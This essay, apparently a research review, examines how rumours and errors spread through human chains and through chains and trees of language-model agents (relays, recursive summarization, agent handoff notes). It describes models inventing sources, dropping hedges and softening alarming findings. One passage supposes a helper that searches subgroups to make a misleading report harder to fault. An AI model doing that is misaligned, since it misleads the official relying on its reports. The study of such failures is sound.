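An earlier study, *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014), found the opposite preference. It traced 16,672 cascades of photos on Facebook, with more than 62 million shares, and identified the rumours through comments that linked to Snopes, a fact-checking website. True rumours averaged 163 shares per upload and false ones 108, which would put w below 1. But 62% of the cascades were false and only 9% true, with the rest mixed or undetermined. A user could therefore see mostly false rumours even though true ones were shared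 more on average.

Vosoughi and colleagues reply that the Facebook sample was smaller, that it ended before false news increased sharply after 2013, and that more shares need not mean deeper, broader or faster spread. Juul and Ugander largely answered the last objection by showing that size was also the main difference between true and false cascades on Twitter. Friggeri and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem with the Facebook sample, which included a rumour only if somebody had posted a Snopes link about it. This favours large cascades and false stories, and they could correct for it only roughly. The preference for falsehood on Twitter is well documented, but it may not hold on every platform or in every period.

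### Sharing a story is different from answering a question

*A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people on social media share news for the same social reasons that they gossip, and that sharing a story doesn't mean believing it. They mostly aren't trying to answer a question. Long before social media, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani described similar behaviour among bored people in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*. When nobody urgently needs accurate information, people pass on reports for entertainment, often labelling them as rumours and not believing them.

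A node in a delegation tree is given a question and told to answer it correctly, which probably matters a lot. Ugander points to experiments in which psychologists encouraged people to consider whether a story was accurate before sharing it, and those people then shared less false news in particular. Every node in effect gets that reminder with each task. The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate of w for helpers who want to be right, and is likely too high.

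In another respect, a falsehood can do more harm in a tree than on Twitter. A Twitter user who likes two stories can share both, so a popular falsehood needn't displace anything, but the helper with room for one line has to drop two of its three reports. Rumours also spread from one person to many, whereas a tree passes many reports up to one official. A falsehood that most nodes never see can still do all its damage if it is selected at the few steps on its path to the top.

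### Rumours that became more accurate

The sociologist Theodore Caplow studied rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War. The soldiers badly needed accurate news, and Caplow found that many rumours became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers in danger tried to check what they heard, and dropped details that officials denied. Rumours also travelled through a few established networks of people who had valued one another's earlier reports, and anyone who proved unreliable tended to lose their place in these networks. Soldiers heard the same story repeatedly, which gave them several chances to correct it. Their main errors were in numbers.

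In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour in a girls' school after the principal had abruptly removed four students from their classroom. The rumour linked the four to some missing examinations. This study also found no distortion, whereas the telephone-game experiments did. When the issue was important to the girls, they passed the planted rumour on more and speculated far more about new ones. Unfounded claims therefore still appeared, even though the girls repeated the planted rumour accurately.

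*It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) reviews further studies in which rumours among soldiers or coworkers about their working lives were nearly always true. Altay, Claidière and Mercier stress that accurate rumours tend to come with precise sources, such as "John told me that Mary was going to be sacked". Listeners who know John can judge whether he would have that information, and can blame him if he was wrong. False rumours more often come from "everybody" or from a well-placed friend of a friend whom nobody can question.

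Their experiments, with 1,824 participants, show how such a source survives retelling. In one, people read a rumour, such as that a bear had escaped from the zoo. They rated its plausibility at 4.11 out of 7 when the speaker had heard it from a friend whose father worked at the zoo, and 3.33 when there was one more friend in between. A replication found a smaller gap, 3.68 against 3.19. When people had to pass a rumour on, they tended to leave out a link, which made the original witness seem closer. In the researchers' simulations, the well-placed source eventually disappeared when each person heard the rumour from only one other, but persisted when people heard it from several. Hearing a rumour from several people can therefore preserve a misleading credential as well as correct mistakes.

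The same shortcut is tempting in a delegation tree. A helper who has read only a summary of a migraine trial may write "The trial found that the drug works", and the official will naturally assume that the helper read the trial.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the three researchers, argues more generally that people are much less gullible than scholars have supposed. He says they compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is well informed, shares their interests and will answer for mistakes. In a review of Mercier's book, Harkness (2020) mentions experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at deciding whom to trust. Harkness's explanation is that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes finding out they were wrong.

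If Mercier is right, people would resist the urgent message about hidden deaths more than Wentworth assumes in his example. But skill at judging messages depends on getting feedback and knowing the source. Most nodes get little feedback and know little about the source, and an AI subagent that exists for one task also has no reputation to lose.

Checking a claim against existing beliefs can also go badly when everyone shares the same ones. German soldiers who invaded Belgium in the First World War believed that priests were inciting civilians to murder and that church towers hid machine guns. According to Shibutani, they had expected no resistance, and they interpreted the Belgian army's guerrilla tactics through what they had heard about French irregulars in 1870. Like Caplow's soldiers, they were in danger and had good reason to want the truth. Rumours often become more plausible as they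 spread, because listeners add details that fit their beliefs and challenge those that don't, which removes implausible details whether or not they are true.

Urgency makes the problem worse. Shibutani found that people evaluate rumours critically when excitement is mild, but when it is intense they act on reports they would otherwise question. In 1955, a week after disastrous floods, the people of Port Jervis, New York, fled town after hearing a rumour that a dam was about to break. Some residents took it on themselves to warn anyone they could reach, much as Wentworth's conscientious helpers would.

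A Facebook chain message shows how corrections can depend on what people can easily check. It promised money to anyone who passed it on, because July that year had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, supposedly for the only time in 823 years. Some month does this about once a year. Friggeri and colleagues found that, as the years passed, people changed the month and the version that was right for the year generally became the popular one, but the 823 years never changed. People can check the month by glancing at a calendar, while checking the 823 years takes some work. In 2013 the message circulated as a photo, which users couldn't easily edit, and a version with the wrong month got more than a million shares, though the researchers say this could be a coincidence.

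### What corrections do

Friggeri and colleagues also found that users were 4.4 times as likely to delete their post of a false rumour if someone had commented on it with a Snopes link. The effect is large, though some of it may reflect who gets corrected, since people with argumentative friends might delete more posts anyway.

Snopes links did little to stop the rumours themselves. Resharing of a false post fell soon after a link appeared, but the link had little effect in the longer term, and 52% of the reshares from these posts came after the first link. One false rumour, about how to recognise a two-way mirror, received 1,346 comments with Snopes links and about 140,000 shares. Each link was attached to one person's copy, and most copies had none. The same could happen in a delegation tree if a checker corrects one helper's report while other branches send up the same mistake.

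Corrections can also spread on their own, but they usually spread less than the rumour. When a rumour claimed that Facebook would start charging for access, users posted 12.7 million copies of it and about 5,000 copies of messages explaining that it was a hoax. Three parodies reached more than 8.6 million copies. One told readers that to keep their account free, they had to dance the Macarena naked on the dining table. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* reports an average of 27.3 shares per false story and 7.12 per debunk in tweets about the 2017 French presidential election. The list of debunks came from one newspaper and may have missed others. Shares of false stories were also rare, with 4,888 among 60 million tweets, or about one in 12,000.

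X (formerly Twitter) tries to solve both problems by attaching the correction to the post. Its Community Notes feature lets users write notes on misleading posts and displays those that people with differing views rate as helpful. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. They compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts that had no displayed note but had spread in the same way before the note appeared.

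After a note appeared, the posts got 46.1% fewer reposts than they would have otherwise. Over the posts' whole lives, the reduction was only 11.6%. Dividing one figure by the other implies that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note. Speed made a large difference:

| Time from post to note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
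| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Even in the fastest group, about half of the reposts came before the note. In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more new views than expected after the note appeared, perhaps because it drew attention to a story that people had forgotten. A delegation tree can avoid such late corrections, since a node can hold a report until someone has checked it.

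The notes also made cascades shallower than their smaller size alone would explain, which suggests that notes had more influence on people who got the post through a chain of reposts than on the author's own followers. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that followers may share the author's beliefs or feel some loyalty to the author. If so, corrections in a delegation tree might work better on nodes with no attachment to the helper who made the mistake.

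Other estimates vary. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement. Both results could be right if notes appear after most of the reposting, since a large effect on the last quarter of reposts is a small effect on the total. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that notes make authors more likely to delete misleading posts, but can also bring them more likes and followers.

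The effect of a note on one reader's decision is the most useful figure to compare with a check in a tree. In X's own randomised test, notes made people 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. If a false story starts out 70% more likely to be shared than a true one, that reduction would still leave it 12% to 28% more likely. Cancelling the advantage would take a reduction of about 41%. The two estimates come from different posts and years, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that a visible correction can remove much of a falsehood's advantage without reversing it.

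Criticism can also make a false story more persuasive. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, studied internet newsgroups where people argued about crime legends. The debunkers inadvertently helped believers refine their stories and relaunch a more "bulletproof" version. In the migraine tree, a reviewer might tell a helper that three recoveries mean little without a comparison with the placebo group. The helper could check the trial and find that just as many placebo patients recovered. Or it could search the subgroups for a comparison that favours the drug, and send up a report that is no more accurate but much harder to fault.

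## Language models retelling text to one another

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had a language model retell stories in a chain. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result as a set of human-like biases, including a tendency to keep threats, gender stereotypes and bad news. One might have expected a model to do better than the people in telephone-game experiments, since it has the whole text in front of it when it passes on a report and has no opinions about nuclear energy to defend.

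A more recent experiment comes closer to a delegation tree because people read the final output. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed each starting text through 100 chains, each made up of 100 separate calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and a fixed instruction, "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader. For each of five kinds of text, about 200 people then read either originals or rewritten versions.

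### Which facts survive

One of the texts was an invented 195-word news article about a city that plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 facts in it. After 100 relays, an average of about nine facts were left, in a message of about 50 words. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 relays. Rewriting the message for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost facts, since the model no longer had the article.

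The city's name survived in every chain and the sum of money in most. People's names, the dates and the vote count survived in roughly a third. Quotes, percentages, hedges and officials' claims mostly disappeared, and half of them were gone within one to three relays. So even the three layers that Claude Code allows by default would be enough to lose many caveats. Later relays did very little further damage.

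Zeng's strong model, by contrast, lost hardly any facts. The texts and models also differed, but the instructions probably explain much of the gap. Zeng's model only had to restate a brief, while Gemini had to select the important points anew at every step.

The relayed article that Ghafouri and Ferrara's participants read makes claims that the original did not, although they describe the process as compression, in which facts disappear and nothing replaces them. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the library project called its timeline unrealistic and pointed to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. The relayed version mentions neither the councilman nor the parks project. It presents his opinion as fact, saying that the library project has "a high probability of schedule delays", and turns the parks figure into a forecast that the library project might go over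 budget by up to 40%. It also gives the start date as January 2024, though the original mentions only the month.

It is unclear how much of this comes from relaying. Unlike Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, Ghafouri and Ferrara had no controls that shortened the original in one step. A single model asked to cut 195 words to 50 might have made some of the same mistakes.

### Toward a calm middle

In another test, the researchers wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely doubtful to absurdly certain. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 relays, the most cautious versions had become more confident and the overconfident ones less so, and the average scores for all ten were around 4.4, within 0.6 points of one another.

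The direction of this transmission bias depends on the starting point. In such a chain, "The drug may help some patients" would probably become firmer and "The drug works" would probably become softer, so relaying can correct an exaggeration. But by the end of the chain, the official can no longer tell from the wording how good the evidence was, even if the helpers who read the trials were confident only when it was good.

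Disagreement also faded as the model retold the texts. A text about personal data began with three viewpoints, each attributed to people who held it. An average of 0.91 of the three survived, by the researchers' keyword count. The model replaced phrases like "some observers suggest" with numbered lists of considerations, and only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs. However, the model did not obviously take sides, as the average score on a five-point scale of advocacy rose only from 1.0 to 1.9.

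The last set of texts were social media posts about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. Another AI model rated their emotional intensity on a seven-point scale, and a post that began "I'M SHAKING" fell from 6.8 to 3.7. Angry, anxious and joyful posts kept their main emotion in about 90% of chains or more, but disgusted posts did so in only 4%, and most of them ended up sounding hopeful.

The final rewrite for a human reader then changed some posts more than the hundred relays before it had. Before the rewrite, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious, and afterwards only 27% were. Most of the others had become hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful also teaches it to be positive. In a delegation tree, a worrying finding about a drug could therefore get through every layer but lose its urgency in the final report that the official reads.

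### Four arguments in one message

One of the five studies comes closest to testing selection because its arguments competed for space. Each text gave two strong arguments and two weak but valid ones about whether to allow apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes, or about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. After 100 relays, the messages contained 25% of the key phrases from the strong arguments and 14% of those from the weak ones. When models relayed each argument alone, the gap nearly disappeared. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

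Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition filters out weaker arguments, as it does when people form opinions. That would be direct evidence that models select for persuasiveness, but the way key phrases were counted may have produced much of the gap between strong and weak arguments. Each argument had a list of eight phrases. Of the two strong arguments about the speaker, one has both "free expression" and "expression" on its list, and the other has both "physical safety" and "safety". The relayed text that participants read reduces all four arguments to the labels "free expression", "educational value", "physical safety" and "institutional reputation". On a strict count, that text contains two of the eight phrases (25%) for each strong argument and one of the eight (12.5%) for each weak argument, although it treats all four alike. This difference of 12.5 percentage points is close to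 the average gap of 13.3 points across the chains about the speaker.

There is also some doubt about which arguments were strong, because the researchers relied on earlier surveys about similar issues and had an AI model, rather than people, rate the new texts. Even if the result holds, the study did not test Wentworth's worry that compelling falsehoods beat dull truths. It compared more and less compelling arguments, without the weak ones being false or the strong ones especially true.

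### What readers thought

The participants who read about sweeteners saw either two originals, one very hedged and one very assertive, or the relayed versions of both. They rated the relayed versions more credible, trustworthy and convincing. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
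| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| I would share it | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

One original text called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called it "an irrefutable fact" that they dictate weight loss. Almost any sober rewrite of either might have seemed more credible, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate a moderately worded original. The assertive text also deserved its higher rating after relaying, because by then it said only that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight, which is true.

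The hedged text is more worrying. The original mentioned "scattered observations" and said that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The relayed version begins "Recent research suggests" and says that people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day. That may well be true of sweeteners, but the original cited no such research. The model added a source and a mechanism along the chain, and readers rated the result a full point more convincing.

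Readers of the original library article got 81% of the factual questions about it right, and readers of the relayed version got 42%. Nearly all of this drop came from two of the four questions, about the number of new jobs and the councilman who objected, because the relayed version contained neither answer. Its readers got 78% and 88% right on the other two questions, so they could evidently understand and remember what was there. They also seem to have noticed that something was missing, since they gave lower ratings for how much information they had.

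These results are the closest to direct evidence that relaying makes a text more convincing and less informative. Most telephone-game experiments measure only how the words change, but here people also judged the resulting texts. However, the researchers asked about credibility only for the sweetener texts and tested recall only for the library article, so they never showed both effects in the same message. Each test also used only one relayed version of each original, and another of the 100 chains might have produced a better or worse one. The researchers also write in the abstract that readers found relayed text more polished, but they didn't ask readers about polish.

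On other topics, relaying made texts less appealing. Ratings of whether the text about the speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.5 to 4.5, as one might expect when the relayed version was only two sentences long. The relayed job posts seemed less genuine. The relayed version of the calmest post was mostly invented. It described a search for housing in three areas near a light rail line, and turned the writer's last day at the old job into the first day at the new one. Readers found it much less genuine than the original but were slightly more willing to share it (2.8 against 2.2 on the seven-point scale).

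These results don't show that false reports beat true ones, because no model had to choose between rival reports, as was also the case in most of the human chains. The false details appeared through drift and survived because no later model had the original to check them against. If models trust relayed text more, as the human readers did, a node that receives both a rough report from someone who read the trial and a smooth summary of a summary might forward the summary.

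### Where long chains settle

Perez and colleagues looked for attractors of the kind Steiner described. They had six models retell 20 human-written texts 50 times, with one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They then measured each text's toxicity (how rude or disrespectful it was), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each of these properties they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

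final = I + s × initial

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it began, and if s is 1, the differences between the starting texts remain unchanged. The attractor's strength is 1 − s, and its position is I/(1 − s), the one value that the line maps to itself. With an s of 0.2, for example, 50 retellings would remove 80% of a text's distance from the attractor.

They found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to nearly zero. Changes in other properties depended on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. In two Llama models, the positivity scores split into two groups, so the attractor estimated from the line lies between them, where few texts ended up.

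The first retelling often predicted later ones poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic, so a developer who tested each model only once would have chosen the more toxic one for a deep chain.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) ran stricter experiments in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, looking for sentences that repeat word for word. When models always chose the likeliest next word, they soon fell into loops. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When word choice was partly random, chains kept producing new sentences for longer. Switching between two models did not entirely prevent repetition, so different models seem to converge on some of the same sentences.

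None of the attractors these two teams describe resembles the seductive conspiracy theory that Steiner worried about. A loop between two synonyms is harmless, and a loss of rudeness is often welcome. But the teams measured style and wording, and a chain could settle on a false claim without becoming easier or harder to read.

### What reduces drift

The most striking errors come from translation. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined instead of the driver. After fifty, the bus was receiving compensation, and there had been an explosion. By the end, the compensation went to a small car that a rock had hit. The explosion made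 the story more dramatic, but the researchers chose this example for illustration and didn't measure whether texts generally became more dramatic.

The damage depended heavily on the conditions. Translation through French lost far fewer facts than translation through Thai, probably because the models had seen less Thai in training. In chains that mixed at least two foreign languages and two models, only about 5% to 8% of the claims in a text still matched the original after ten rounds. Two changes helped:

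- **Less randomness.** At a temperature close to zero, which makes a model choose the likeliest next word nearly every time, accuracy slipped a little in the first two rounds and then held steady.
- **Stricter instructions.** Models preserved more facts when the prompt told them not to add, omit or change any details.

Using two different models did not reliably help. With French, the mixture did slightly worse than either model alone, and with Thai it fell between them. This qualifies the suggestion that a tree should consult different people instead of copies of one person. Variety helps when someone can compare independent answers, but in a single chain each model passes on the other's mistakes.

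These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the best ones in 2026. Stronger models still have the problem, however. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that even GPT 5.4 scored below 60% after 100 successive edits to a document. Some evidence also suggests that models can repair text they receive from people. In 700 five-step chains of people, models or both, the final text tended to preserve the meaning well when a model refined a person's summary.

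### Telling models to be accurate

If instructions matter this much, an experiment's result may depend on a few words in the prompt. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that used groups of language models to simulate social behaviour, and argues that many had the expected result written into their instructions.

One of the studies it reran was a telephone game. The original researchers had told each model to pass the message on "as accurately as possible" and found that messages survived fairly well. The auditors repeated this with GPT-3.5 in chains of 15, with 100 chains for each version of the instructions. When they removed the request for accuracy, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. When they told the models to be as inaccurate as possible, the drift was not significantly different from that with no instruction about accuracy.

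That last comparison doesn't show that the model distorts a message as much by default as when the aim is to garble it. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.079), and the measure was overall similarity of meaning, which might barely change when a "may" is dropped. There is better evidence that text drifts faster without the request for accuracy, at least for GPT-3.5.

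The request for accuracy is a flaw in a simulation of human gossip, because nobody gives people that instruction before they gossip, but it is a normal part of a delegation tree's design. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. A designer can and should put the request in the standing instructions that every subagent receives. Experiments without it therefore probably exaggerate how much a well-designed tree would drift.

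A request for accuracy doesn't specify what to leave out. Unlike a translator, a node that has to turn forty pages into a sentence can't obey an instruction to omit nothing. "Three patients stopped having migraines altogether" is accurate despite what it leaves out. The library article lost most of its facts because each model had to pick the important parts, and the models evidently didn't treat the hedges and sources as important. An instruction to keep hedges and sources might work better than a general request for accuracy. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest testing other instructions but have not yet done so.

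### Different habits from people

Gemini's chains differ from the human ones in ways that matter for Wentworth's argument. In several of the human experiments, people made messages more alarming and added their own opinions, while Gemini made alarming messages calmer and removed other people's opinions. Moussaïd and colleagues' simulated chains usually ended at an extreme, whereas Gemini's sweetener texts ended in the middle. Acerbi and Stubbersfield did find the human bias toward bad news in an older model, but they also used different texts, so it is hard to say why Gemini's results differ.

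If the Gemini pattern holds more widely, the messages with the highest memetic fitness among models differ from the ones Wentworth imagined. "The manufacturer is hiding deaths" might reach the official as "Some safety questions remain." This would protect the official if the original claim were false, but it would be disastrous if the claim were true. A sentence such as "Research suggests a moderate benefit for some patients" would probably pass through many layers unchanged, whether or not any research suggested it. It would also be harder to catch, because it sounds like something a careful helper would write.

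## Trees in use: book summaries and teams of AI agents

The models in the retelling chains never had to combine reports from several helpers, which nodes in a working tree do routinely. OpenAI built an early tree of this kind for ordinary prose. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels by summarizing summaries. Christiano was on the team, and the method takes its task-splitting from iterated amplification.

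### A novel in four layers

A program first cuts the novel into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words each. The model summarizes each passage in about 100 words at most, summarizes those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and then combines the results in groups of up to eight until one summary remains. This usually takes four layers, including the one that summarizes the original passages.

Each node merges inputs that cover different parts of the book, rather than choosing among rival answers. That kind of choice occurred only in training, when the model wrote two summaries of the same text and a paid worker picked the better one. The model then learned to write the kind of summary that workers picked.

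The branches are partly connected, because each node also receives its own layer's summaries of earlier parts of the book to help it follow the plot. If the summary of chapter two contains a mistake, the model receives that mistake when it summarizes chapter three, so the tree contains the kind of sequence in which cascades can form.

### Judging a summary by the layer below

Workers judged each summary against the text the model had worked from. At the bottom of the tree, that text was a passage of the novel. At every higher level, it was a set of summaries, and the workers did not consult the book. This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took a worker more than 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as a single step of the tree.

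A node near the top could therefore earn full marks for faithfully repeating a mistake. The guidelines required accuracy and asked for a "[maybe]" where the reader was unsure, but workers could check accuracy only against the layer below. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone doesn't, and the model wrote that it was a marriage proposal. A proposal is a more important event than a dance, so there would be good reason to keep it in the next layer's summary, which is written without access to the text about the dance.

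To test the finished summaries, OpenAI had two workers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still significantly worse than those written by people.

Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the model's work on any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from layer to layer. The raters' knowledge probably mattered too, because workers who rated one step knew only the text it started from, while those who rated the finished summary had read the book. False statements don't explain the whole drop, though, since the summaries often read like lists of events.

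Merging can also lose a theme that no single passage makes important. Wu and colleagues give the example of a growing love or resentment that shows only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A rare side effect could disappear from the migraine tree in the same way if each trial had only one or two cases. But a striking, unimportant detail can survive. One version of the model, trained only to imitate human summaries, wrote a summary of Barack Obama's memoir that mentioned a woman called Laura whose breast cancer had spread to her bones, but not that Obama had won an election. The version that also learned from workers' choices left Laura out and covered the main events of the presidency.

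Workers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so their judgments were least reliable near the top of the tree, where mistakes had piled up. Training the model on the whole tree gave no better results than training it on one small part near the bottom, and Wu and colleagues suspect that the poor input summaries were one reason.

They also describe an alternative that they found appealing but did not try. Workers would judge each summary as an account of the part of the book it covered, using the lower summaries as an aid, and could consult the original when these were contradictory or confusing. This approach was difficult because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and it would have made the workers' job harder. It might well have reduced the accumulation of errors. But a worker might never have looked up the marriage proposal, because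 it was neither contradictory nor confusing.

### Invented details that went no further

Results from a later summary tree are more reassuring. *RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) groups related passages of a document, has GPT-3.5 summarize each group, and repeats the process with the summaries. In a manual check of 150 summaries from 40 stories, six (4%) contained something invented, such as a claim that two characters were sisters. None of these inventions appeared in the layer above.

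This is evidence that not every falsehood moves up the tree, but six cases are very few. The inventions were also minor, and minor details tend to disappear whether or not they are true. A RAPTOR summary is on average 28% as long as the texts it combines. If each detail had a 28% chance of surviving a merge, all six inventions would disappear by chance about 14% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show whether the upper nodes detected the falsehoods, or what would happen to an invention that seemed important.

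Sarthi and colleagues also found that the inventions had no noticeable effect when a model used the tree to answer questions. RAPTOR has an advantage over a tree that delivers only its top summary, because it searches all the layers at once, including the original text. On questions about books and film scripts, it scored 30.8 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 21.6 for OpenAI's summarizer. Most of that gap seems to come from having the original text, since in a separate comparison the same search method scored 29.3 with the original passages alone and 30.9 with the summaries added.

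GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and newer models can read far more text at once, so the older models' error rates are a poor guide to how well the best models of 2026 would summarize a novel. But AI agents still summarize summaries whenever they hand over long pieces of work, and two experiments from 2026 measured what gets lost.

### Copying truth and error alike

Zeng's relay experiment, in which a strong model kept nearly all of twelve facts over six handoffs, used five message formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every name and number, and three structured formats. The format hardly mattered for the strong model. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost 22 percentage points of the facts between the first and last handoffs in free prose, but only 5 points when it used a form with six fixed headings, such as "people" and "prohibitions". But it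 lost 20% of the facts just by filling in the form, so the instructed prose still ended with more of the facts, 82% against 75%.

The formats preserved mistakes about as well as facts. The wrong names that Zeng planted lasted to the end in 83% to 100% of chains, and the right names lasted in 86% to 100% of matching chains without the planted errors. The preference w for forwarding false messages was therefore close to 1. A wrong name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

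### Handing over unfinished work

Somebody had already written down the facts in Zeng's experiment, but agents in a delegation tree often have to work them out first. Liu (2026) studied this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text-based games whose rules the player isn't told. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt earns between 0 and 5 points. A 300-character note can state all the rules of a game, and models given such a note by the designer nearly always did well.

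Liu compared two setups. In one, a single agent made eight attempts and remembered them all. In the other, eight agents worked in a line, each making one attempt and then writing a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the line. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its own experience was lost in the notes. For four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

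Further variants showed where the loss arose. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score over the last four attempts on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What each new agent had to go on | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the full record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
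| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss, and a single round of compression caused a loss of about 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note added another 1.8 points, or 70% of the total loss. This share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for a weaker model. Even the strongest models can therefore lose a lot by summarizing summaries.

Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, but some rules take several attempts to work out. Until then, the only evidence for a rule is a set of odd observations that no single agent can interpret. Agents leave these out of their notes because their importance isn't yet clear, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. Summaries of a novel lose the scattered signs of resentment in the same way. The results fit this explanation, since games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve within two attempts showed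 almost no loss. Asking for better notes didn't help much. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

More encouragingly, agents passed on wrong statements less often than correct ones. When a GPT-6.1 Sol agent stated a rule correctly in its note, the next agent did too in 89% of cases. When an agent got a rule wrong, the next one repeated the error in 60% of cases and corrected it in 16%. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 87%, 49% and 20%. That makes w roughly 0.7 for Sol and 0.6 for Astra. This is probably because each agent played the game before writing its note and could see whether the inherited rules worked, whereas Zeng's models had nothing to test a name against.

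But this disadvantage did not keep false claims out of the notes on the hardest games. On the ten games in the table, true rules made up 16% of the text of GPT-6.1 Sol's later notes and false claims made up 18%. Most of the rest described what had happened in one particular attempt. An agent apparently could not find the true rules or rule out the false ones in one attempt at such a game.

Some current agents rely on running summaries. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that reads new web pages, merges them into its previous summary, and plans its next search from the summary alone. This does better on several research benchmarks than keeping the full history in view. In one test, more than 59% of searches that kept the full history ran out of space before reaching an answer. This doesn't contradict Liu's results, which come from games short enough for a model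 to reread every attempt. Those results suggest storing the full record and consulting it when writing each new summary.

### Teams that split and merge

The notes in Liu's experiment passed down a single line. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) tested a branching system. Llama 3 70B, an open model, split puzzles into parts, solved the parts and merged the solutions. In one puzzle, it had to join a particular letter from each word in a long list. Mistakes in the parts often carried over into the merged answer.

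In their basic formula, the final answer is right only if every split, every merge and every part is right. The tree in the migraine example has four splits, four merges and nine bottom answers, so if each step were right 99% of the time, the final answer would be right 0.99^17 = 84% of the time. Splitting is worthwhile only if answering the undivided problem directly would succeed less often than that. In the letter puzzle, when the prompt included examples of the same task, splitting began to help somewhere between 20 and 50 words.

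The formula doesn't account for correction. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues told the merging model that it could fix mistakes in the partial solutions, and sometimes it did, by setting them aside and solving the whole puzzle itself. It could do this because it had the original puzzle. A helper with only three summaries of trials can't start again from the trials themselves.

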